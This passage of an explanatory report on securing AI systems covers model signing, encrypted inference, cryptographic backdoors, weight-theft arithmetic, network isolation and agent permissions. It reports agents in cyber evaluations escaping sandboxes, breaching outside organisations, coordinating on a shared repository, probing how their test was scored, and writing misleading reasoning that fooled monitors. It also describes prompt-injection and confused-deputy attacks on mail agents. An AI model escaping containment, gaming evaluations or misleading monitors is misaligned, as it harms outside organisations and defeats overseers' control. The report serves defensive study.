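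Running many tests at once makes false alarms more likely. If the provider compares the filters on 20 independent categories of mail and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a warning, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if nothing has changed.

A small test, by contrast, can miss a real rise in the error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the provider would need about 3,800 messages for each filter if it tested the filters on separate samples. Testing both on the same messages usually requires fewer. Because a finding of "no significant difference" could just mean that the test was too small, the provider should decide in advance how large a rise it can accept, then require enough evidence to rule out anything larger.

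Some errors should be enough on their own to prevent a release. For example, the provider could refuse to release any filter that blocks password-reset messages from a fixed list of banks. A programmer can write this check as an ordinary regression test. Designing the rest of the evaluation requires statistical training and the ability to build adaptive attacks. Even then, tests on ordinary mail won't reveal what the filter does with "zephyr".

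### Release, monitoring and rollback

Someone could replace the model after testing and before release, by accident or on purpose. The person who approves the release should therefore approve a specific file, identified by its cryptographic hash, and the deployment system should reject any other file. The approval record should include the test results and the known weaknesses that the provider has decided to accept. Judging those weaknesses requires someone who knows what the model is for.

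Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. If the filter's language model receives written instructions about what counts as spam, editing one sentence of them may change its behaviour more than a month of retraining. ETSI recommends logging changes to such instructions.

After release, the provider should watch for sudden changes in what the filter lets through. But users' reports will also become training data for the next version, which gives the spammer another chance. ETSI requires developers to check data again when they revise a model in response to feedback. Megas and colleagues give the example of a model that watches a network for intruders and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker could trigger its alarm repeatedly without doing any harm, until it learned to treat the attack as a false alarm.

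If something goes wrong, engineers can restore an earlier version of the model. Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to go back to an older one. Engineers do the same with other software, but a safe version of a model is harder to find. If poisoned messages entered the data in March and nobody noticed until September, the August filter probably has the same backdoor. The February filter doesn't have it, but it wasn't trained on spam from the last seven months. The provider may do better to turn the model off for a while and rely on simple rules and lists of blocked senders. Booth and colleagues suggest having such alternatives ready.

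When the provider retires the filter, ETSI requires it to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The provider should also delete the old checkpoints. The bill of materials can help locate these checkpoints and any other models the company built from the filter.

### What the standards ask for

Organisations outside the US government can use the guidance by Booth and colleagues voluntarily, and it is explicitly a starting point rather than a checklist. ETSI's document distinguishes between what an organisation "shall" do to conform and what it "should" do.

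| Subject | Booth and colleagues | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Verify origin where known; record where it is unknown | Document its source and how the developer obtained it (required) |
| Weights | Allow only indirect access; monitor their integrity | Protect them in proportion to the risk if they could be confidential (required) |
| Models from outside | Verify, scan and test before use | Run evaluations again (required) |
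| File formats | Consider safer ones | No provision |
| Retrained models | Test again | Test major updates as new versions (recommended) |
| Recovery | Set criteria for stopping and rolling back | Create and test a recovery plan (required) |
| Disposal | No AI-specific recommendation | Delete data and configuration details securely (required) |

NIST published the guidance in July 2024 to carry out an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the guidance as final in May 2026. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) also presented it as part of the agency's current work.

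ETSI adopted its document as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, after publishing an earlier version as a technical specification that April. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. Estonia's version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025 and lists no related EU directive or regulation, so conforming to the standard probably doesn't by itself establish that a developer complies with the EU's AI Act.

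The Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues is a draft that covers an organisation's whole security programme, including its use of AI products from other companies, so much of it isn't aimed at developers. For protecting AI systems, it says standard cybersecurity practices apply to seven of the ten outcomes on managing suppliers. The other three mostly concern data and how open suppliers are about their training methods. The draft recommends giving the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware.

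NIST closed comments on this preliminary draft in January 2026 and planned to release a fuller public draft that year. In late 2026, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no newer draft. NIST has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in much of the page's text, but the draft keeps its old title.

Some reviewers asked NIST to explain its priority ratings more clearly. *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of NIST slides from April, includes the option of rating each item by how much AI changes the usual security work, which would help a security team see where it needs new skills. The slides also announce a separate series on security controls for AI, including a volume for developers, with publication planned for 2026 and early 2027. NIST expects those controls to be largely similar to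 the ones any software needs.

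## What can cryptography protect in an AI system?

A hash lets the email provider detect changes to a model file, but only if the recorded hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace both the file and the hash will go undetected. A digital signature prevents this. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key, which the provider uses to check the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes this check.

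### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed free software for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced version 1.0 that April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The signature format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, covers all of a model's files together, including the weights, the configuration and sometimes the datasets. Signing takes three steps:

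1. The software computes a hash of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

To verify the model, a user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the hashes with those in the manifest and checks the signature with the public key. Changing a single bit of a 14-gigabyte file changes its hash, so verification fails.

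The user also needs to know whose public key it is, because a spammer can sign files too. A company can publish its key, use a certificate, or use Sigstore, a free service that lets an engineer sign with an existing login instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to the engineer's identity and records the signature in a public log. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the signer's expected identity and the login provider that confirms it. Someone who steals the engineer's account can still sign as the engineer, but the company may notice the unexpected entry in the log.

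### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose the provider unknowingly trained its filter on the spammer's "zephyr" messages. It signs the finished model and licenses it to a smaller email company, whose software reports that the signature is valid. The signature correctly shows that the files came from the provider and haven't been altered since it signed them, but the filter still lets through any spam that contains "zephyr".

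Verification would have failed if an intruder had changed the weight for "zephyr" from -1 to -2 in transit. It would also have failed if someone had set it to 0, which would have removed the backdoor.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists helping to prevent model and dataset poisoning as one of the benefits of signing. Signing helps only against changes made after the model or dataset is signed.

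### Encryption in storage and in transit

Encrypting a checkpoint protects it from a thief who copies the disk, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. It doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the server that runs the model, because that server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, encrypts prompts and downloads as they travel between two machines. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that TLS can't protect a model from changes after the connection ends.

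During ordinary inference, the prompt, the answer and the weights are unencrypted in the server's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) notes that anyone with enough control of the machine or physical access to it can read them. Cryptographers and chip makers have four main ways to reduce the trust that users or model owners must place in whoever runs the computation.

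| Technique | What it hides | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Prompts, answers and weights, from the machine's operator | The chip makers, the software inside the protected area and the machine's physical security |
| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts and answers, from the server that runs the model | The encryption scheme, and the server to run the right model |
| Secure multiparty computation | Prompts, weights or both, from the other parties | The parties to follow the protocol, and any helpers not to collude |
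| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Weights, from the user; the provider still sees the prompt | The proof system, and the published fingerprint of the model |

### Confidential computing on GPUs

In confidential computing, the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models encrypt data in memory and on the links between chips, with keys that the operator doesn't have. Before sending a prompt, the user's software can request an attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software it has loaded. The user's software can check the signature using the chip maker's keys.

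Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, compared ordinary and confidential runs on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In confidential mode, well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, training lost 10% to 13%, and untuned standard inference software lost 30% to 40%. The calculations weren't slower, and most of the avoidable slowdown came from sending the GPU many small commands over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode, but only 1.04 times as long when the software sent all the commands as one bundle.

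Other measurements are less favourable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on the older H100. Confidential mode reduced their throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by confidential throughput instead of ordinary throughput. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 while repeatedly swapping models in and out, which meant encrypting and decrypting the weights every time. Ordinary throughput was 45% to 70% higher, so confidential mode lost about 31% to 41%.

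The guarantee also depends on nobody tampering with the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext, and someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to extract the keys that sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that these keys also compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, letting an attacker run AI workloads that appear protected but are not.

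Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the operating system's kernel. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither plans to release mitigations. Both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products are meant to prevent.

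That position is hard to reconcile with the main reason for buying confidential computing, which is to avoid having to trust the cloud operator. The operator has physical access to every machine. Customers still get useful protection from other tenants and remote intruders, but they also need some reason to believe the data centre is well guarded.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The user encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the result.

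The two-word spam filter would be easy to run this way. The server multiplies the encrypted word counts by 0.8 and -0.5 and adds the results, and the user decrypts the score and compares it with the threshold. A language model is much harder to run because it also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots. The usual scheme, CKKS, can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so developers approximate these functions with polynomials. CKKS also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the encrypted data needs a slow refresh.

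Processing a 128-token prompt under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) with a model of 8 billion weights took 366.4 seconds on one H100 GPU in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, this takes a small fraction of a second.

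Those figures cover only reading the prompt. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) measured text generation with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. Without optimisation, each token took 4,668.5 seconds, or about 78 minutes. In another arrangement, the user's computer decrypted the scores and chose each token, and had to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens, or about 18 minutes per token.

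Fan and colleagues assume that the server is honest but curious, meaning it runs the right calculation but tries to learn the prompt. A server that ran a cheaper model instead would break that assumption, and encryption alone wouldn't reveal the swap.

### Secure multiparty computation

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. One method is to split each number into random shares. Suppose a user's email contains the word "free" twice. The user splits the count of 2 into 37 and 65. These add up to 102, and keeping only the last two digits gives 2. The user sends 37 to one server and 65 to another, and neither number alone reveals anything about the count.

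To avoid decimals, both servers use 8 as the weight for "free" instead of 0.8. The first computes 8 × 37 = 296 and keeps the last two digits, 96. The second computes 8 × 65 = 520 and keeps 20. The user adds 96 and 20 to get 116, keeps 16, and divides by 10 to get the correct score of 1.6. If the servers compared their shares, they would learn the count.

In multiparty computation, servers can multiply by a known weight without communicating, but they must exchange messages many times to compute the functions between a neural network's layers. Speed therefore depends heavily on the connection between the servers. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveyed 62 systems that use multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption or both. Only one of the 1,891 pairs was directly comparable, because the systems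 in the other pairs differed in things like the model, what they protected and which overheads they counted. A single overhead figure for multiparty computation would therefore mean little.

The largest model any of the 62 systems had run under conventional protection had 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues extrapolate that a model with about 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours of computing per token, gigabytes of data movement and terabytes of communication for the initial setup.

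### Proofs of inference

A customer who pays for a large model may want evidence that the provider didn't use a cheaper one. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the model's weights. The provider then proves, without revealing the weights, that a given answer came from running them on a given prompt.

Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

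*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This check takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail it. Proofs of inference apply related random tests to committed values, so the checker doesn't need to see the matrices.

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion weights and found that it took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. General-purpose systems are slower. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports 599 seconds for GPT-2.

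Proving a 2,000-token answer probably takes much less than the 18 days cited in *DiFR* (2025), which calls such proofs impractical. That estimate multiplies the 803 seconds zkLLM needed to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights by 2,000. But *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight and token, which implies that the 803 seconds already covered about 2,000 tokens. Longer proofs also take less time per token. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving eight times as many tokens took only about 1.8 times as long.

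*Sable* itself needs roughly 15 to 25 milliseconds per token for a model with 32 billion weights, or 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU. Its proofs aren't yet zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay secret, but the paper cites a zero-knowledge system, FlashProve, that runs at a similar speed. Proofs of inference may therefore become practical well before homomorphic encryption does. They prove only that the provider ran the weights it committed to, so a model with a backdoor would still pass.

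### Backdoors that queries can't find

Cryptography can also help an attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits in it.

The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, whoever trains a model, by any method, can add a backdoor that no efficient test can find using only queries to the model. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

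The construction uses digital signatures. The company treats each application as a message *m* followed by some unimportant digits *s*, and builds a signature check into the model. If *h* is the honest model, with outputs 1 for approval and -1 for refusal, the altered model is

*h*′(*m*, *s*) = −*h*(*m*, *s*) if *s* is a valid signature of *m*, and *h*(*m*, *s*) otherwise

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester could find a difference only by forging a signature. For a scheme with 128-bit security, a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have about one chance in a trillion of succeeding. Someone who sees a working application can't adapt it, because the signature is valid only for that message. The "zephyr" backdoor is much cruder, since anyone who learns the word can use it.

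An auditor who reads the altered model's code or weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure but replaces the random numbers it starts from with others that only look random. The proof that this backdoor stays hidden assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof covers a simple kind of network whose first layer stays random, so it doesn't directly apply to language models.

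Both theorems concern an attacker who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only plant mislabelled examples is in a weaker position. The attack works only if training can learn the trigger rule from the poisoned labels, and in that case a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Experiments on four language models agreed with this argument. In practice, the defender's problem is getting examples of a trigger that nobody has noticed.

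### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make a backdoor survive further training by rewriting the network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient steps don't change its weights. As a defence, they suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that needs a larger change.

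In 2025, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other cryptographers proved that some backdoors can be removed without first being detected. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum, like the spam score. To score an email with counts (2, 0), the user picks random counts such as (5, 3) and has the model score both (7, 3) and (5, 3). The model returns 4.1 and 2.5, and the difference, 1.6, is the correct score.

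Each of the two queries looks random by itself, so neither is likely to contain the attacker's trigger. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the difference between its two answers is probably right too. The method works only if the correct answers follow a rule with a suitable mathematical structure, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody knows such a rule for deciding whether an email is spam or a loan is sound.

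### What each specialist has to learn

A cryptographer who wants to run a model under encryption has to learn which errors the model can tolerate. Fan and colleagues' polynomials are accurate only within a chosen range, and a wider range needs more complicated polynomials. Language models produce a few internal numbers so much larger than the rest that the range would have to be very wide, so developers transform the weights to spread these numbers out. Someone then has to check that the model still answers well, which no security proof covers. The cryptographer also needs to know how training can go wrong. A proof that a company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data wouldn't rule out Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

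A machine learning specialist needs to know where each key is, who can use it and how to replace it after a theft, but doesn't need to design a signature scheme and shouldn't try. A common mistake would be to download a public key from the same place as the model, since an attacker who replaced one could replace both. The specialist also needs to check whether a protocol's assumptions hold for the organisations running it. For example, a protocol that relies on two servers not colluding offers little protection if the same company runs both.

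## What do network security and isolation contribute?

Once a server decrypts the weights to run a model, encryption no longer protects them, so network security has to limit who can reach that server and what can leave it. Companies have long protected payment records and source code this way. Weights are harder to copy out of a network than such data because they make a very large file, but some of the programs inside a model developer's network are AI agents that may try to get out themselves.

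### The parts of a developer's network

A large developer's network usually has at least five parts.

| Part | What it does | Connections it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Computes updates to the weights on many GPUs | Training data, weight storage |
| Weight storage | Keeps checkpoints and finished models | Training cluster, inference servers |
| Inference servers | Run finished models for customers | Weight storage, the customers' gateway |
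| Research machines | Let staff write code, read email and start training runs | The internet, the service that starts runs |
| Test environments | Run agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers | The model under test, sometimes software packages |

Segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks every connection between them that the work doesn't require. If a researcher opens a malicious attachment, the attacker can use the researcher's laptop to read email and start training runs, but not to open weight storage. This protection disappears if someone copies the weights to the laptop for convenience. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware.

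Outbound limits control what traffic can leave a network. The strictest common rule blocks all outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved destinations. This hinders theft, as well as intruders whose software has to contact them for instructions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April 2026 and took about 150 product engineers off other work.

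Monitoring records connections and raises an alert when something looks unusual, such as a machine probing hundreds of others, but it only helps if someone responds.

Rate limits cap how many requests each customer may send, which stops one customer from overloading the service and slows down attacks that need many queries. The extraction attack that took about 3 million queries would take 35 days at one query per second. With 100 accounts it would take about eight hours, so a limit per account does little against someone who can open more accounts.

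### Stealing a trillion weights

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each in one byte. The file is then 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. An intruder who can send data out at 1 gigabit per second, which is 125 million bytes per second, needs

10¹² / (1.25 × 10⁸) = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. He could start after the security staff go home and finish before midnight. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 100 kilobytes per second, he needs

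10¹² / 10⁵ = 10,000,000 seconds

or about 116 days. The cap doesn't prevent the theft, but it gives the staff almost four months to notice. RAND (2024), in a report called *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists the size of leading models among its main assumptions, because size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. RAND, a US research organisation, also points out that most people who use the weights don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them an interface that makes copying difficult.

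The thief can shorten those 116 days by rounding the weights to fewer bits before sending them, as developers routinely do to make a model cheaper to run. At four bits per weight the transfer takes 58 days, and at two bits it takes 29, though the copy will probably be worse. The thief can also send parts of the file from several machines at once. Ten machines, each allowed 100 kilobytes per second, would send the original file in under 12 days, so the cap has to apply to the total leaving the network.

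Outbound data is harder to cap on servers that must also send legitimate traffic. Suppose the inference servers send customers a total of 10 megabytes of text per second. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second would block 99% of that traffic. A thief who controlled the servers could disguise the weights as answers to his own accounts and, using only 1% of the traffic, get the whole file out in 116 days. To detect the theft from traffic volume, someone would have to notice a 1% change in traffic that already varies with the time of day.

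One possible defense is to check that the model would really have produced each answer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that runs alongside its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's stated aim is to protect the integrity of the outputs, but this kind of check should also make it harder to hide a stolen file in them.

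Network limits don't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a pocket-sized terabyte drive and carrying it out. The cap also doesn't protect small secrets, since a 100-kilobyte description of a training method could leave the network in one second. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to secure than its weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the argument to research methods, some of which an insider could pass on in a short conversation.

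### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. It groups attackers by their resources and defines five security levels based on which groups a system could probably withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, includes a count of 38 distinct ways to attack.

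| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

The levels are defined by the attackers a system can withstand, so the same defences can drop to a lower level as attackers improve. For example, a system that could withstand a criminal gang in 2024 may not withstand the same gang once it uses AI agents.

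Laboratories don't publish which security level they have reached, and the speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate. Level 5 still seems distant. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal from members of the RAND team for a national "sprint" to reach it, which suggests that the leading companies have not yet done so. A first version of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

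In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights, but says it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would slow its staff, but had done little on the physical security those environments would need. It expected to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. A company that sells access to its models can't isolate everything, because customers have to be able to reach the models.

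These are a company's statements about itself, and it withholds details that could help an attacker. Outsiders can learn more from cases where isolation fails.

### OpenAI's agents and the shared repository

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so safety depended heavily on the sandboxes. According to OpenAI's technical report, the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal repository, which could reach the internet to fetch them.

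Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the repository and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their test, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

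A sandbox without a direct internet connection can still be connected to the internet if it can reach a service that has access, and someone takes over that service. OpenAI had assumed that such a sandbox was cut off. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but the same service, a shared repository, wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents could leave messages there. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The repository connected about 720,000 pairs of agents (1,200 × 1,199 / 2), although no two sandboxes were directly linked.

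The monitoring worked better than the response to what it found. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the repository crashed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and closed the route they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. The people leading the July response didn't yet understand why the message board mattered.

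OpenAI has since removed the repository from its research sandboxes and restricted outbound access across its research clusters. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even through another service, except for a controlled cache of web content that some tasks need. Two independent layers, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, are meant to enforce these limits so that a single flaw is no longer enough to allow an escape. OpenAI is also adding alerts for unusual volumes of outgoing data.

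In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the system would catch a different incident.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic's later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

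All four incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, the company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to defeat any network control. Anthropic and its partner had each failed to check that the environment was sealed, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred in a sealed environment.

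The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything. In a letter from the US Congress, Rep. Casar's office objected that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. In three months, a thief limited to 100 kilobytes per second could send out more than three-quarters of the terabyte model. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, but the comparison shows how much the protection from a slow transfer rate depends on someone watching.

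Anthropic now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to block all outside connections except the one to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real tests begin. It wants a monitor to follow each run and stop it if the model acts outside the test's permitted limits.

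A model's reasoning can mislead monitors that rely on it. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the malicious package because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. A network log would have shown a connection to a public address whatever the model wrote.

Network engineers could have supplied most of these remedies without knowing anything about machine learning. But Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An engineer who knew only about networks would have had no reason to look for a security problem in unsolvable tasks.

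### Harmful requests in ordinary traffic

Isolation can't be the main defence for a model that has to serve the public. Suppose a customer with a valid account asks a chatbot to summarise two CVs in separate requests, and one CV contains a hidden instruction. Both requests come from the same computer, go to the same address and contain a few kilobytes of encrypted text. A firewall that checks addresses and volumes can't distinguish between them.

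The developer can decrypt and inspect the requests at its gateway. Conventional intrusion detection often looks for known patterns, which works fairly well when an attack needs a particular sequence of bytes to trigger a bug. It works badly here because, as David C said of phrase filters, an attacker can reword the request. The same words can also be harmless from someone else, as when a program's maintainer asks for help finding flaws in it.

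Limiting the volume of outbound data doesn't stop a harmful answer either. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, or one 250-millionth of the stolen terabyte, and would pass under the cap in 0.04 seconds.

Recognising such a request requires interpreting its text, so this is done by classifiers like Anthropic's. A network engineer can ensure that every request passes through the classifiers, but testing the classifiers takes different skills.

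AI agents need some network connections to do their work, and attackers can misuse those connections. An administrator can block an email agent from contacting unknown websites, but the agent must still be able to reach the mail server. If a hidden instruction makes it email a confidential file to a stranger, the message goes to the mail server over a connection the administrator has approved. Preventing this depends on limiting which files the agent can open and whom it can email.

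## How should identities and permissions be managed for models and agents?

Administrators use identity and access management to control which files an email agent can open and whom it can email. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by checking a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation determines whether that person or program may carry out the requested action. Delegation allows one party to act with some of another's rights, as when an employee lets an assistant read her calendar but not her mail.

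### Whose authority an agent uses

Suppose a company gives each of its 500 employees a mail assistant. The simplest arrangement is for all the assistants to share one service account, with a key that opens every mailbox. Someone who hijacks one assistant may be able to read everyone's mail. The mail server's log records only the service account, so investigators can't tell from it whose assistant was hijacked.

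The company could instead let each assistant log in as its user. An attacker who hijacks the assistant of Maria, a sales manager, could then reach one mailbox instead of 500, along with everything else Maria can open, and the log would record the attacker's actions as hers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that people commonly share their credentials with agents. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action, which matters most in areas such as payments and health records.

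A better option is a short-lived token, a digital pass that an authorisation server issues for one task. When Maria asks for a reply to a customer, the token could identify the assistant as acting for her and allow it to read that conversation and one project folder and to send one message. The token could expire after ten minutes. The log can then record both Maria and the assistant. But someone has to define such narrow permissions, and the assistant has to request another token if it needs a second folder.

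Fisher and Galluzzo are particularly critical of long-lived keys, which developers often leave in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them. Anyone who copies a token can also use it until it expires, unless the system requires proof that the sender holds a matching private key. They also warn that an agent may try many routes to its goal and pick up forgotten credentials on the way, so broad access is riskier for an agent than for a person. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies likewise recommends a distinct identity and narrow privileges for every agent.

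But even a ten-minute token usually can't express everything Maria meant. It may allow one message to one customer without specifying which facts from the project folder belong in that message.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to send his debugging output to it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

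The operating system had correctly identified the compiler and confirmed that it was allowed to write in that directory. Hardy blames the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. Checking the file name wouldn't have been a good fix, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some people had legitimate reasons to send output there.

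His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file only, and the customer would supply one for the output file. The customer would have no capability for the bills, so he couldn't pass one to the compiler.

Maria's assistant can become a confused deputy if it follows a stranger's emailed instruction to attach her company's merger plan to the reply. The assistant presents a valid token, the file server confirms that Maria may read the plan, and the mail server confirms that she may send mail. A stronger login wouldn't help, because nobody has impersonated her.

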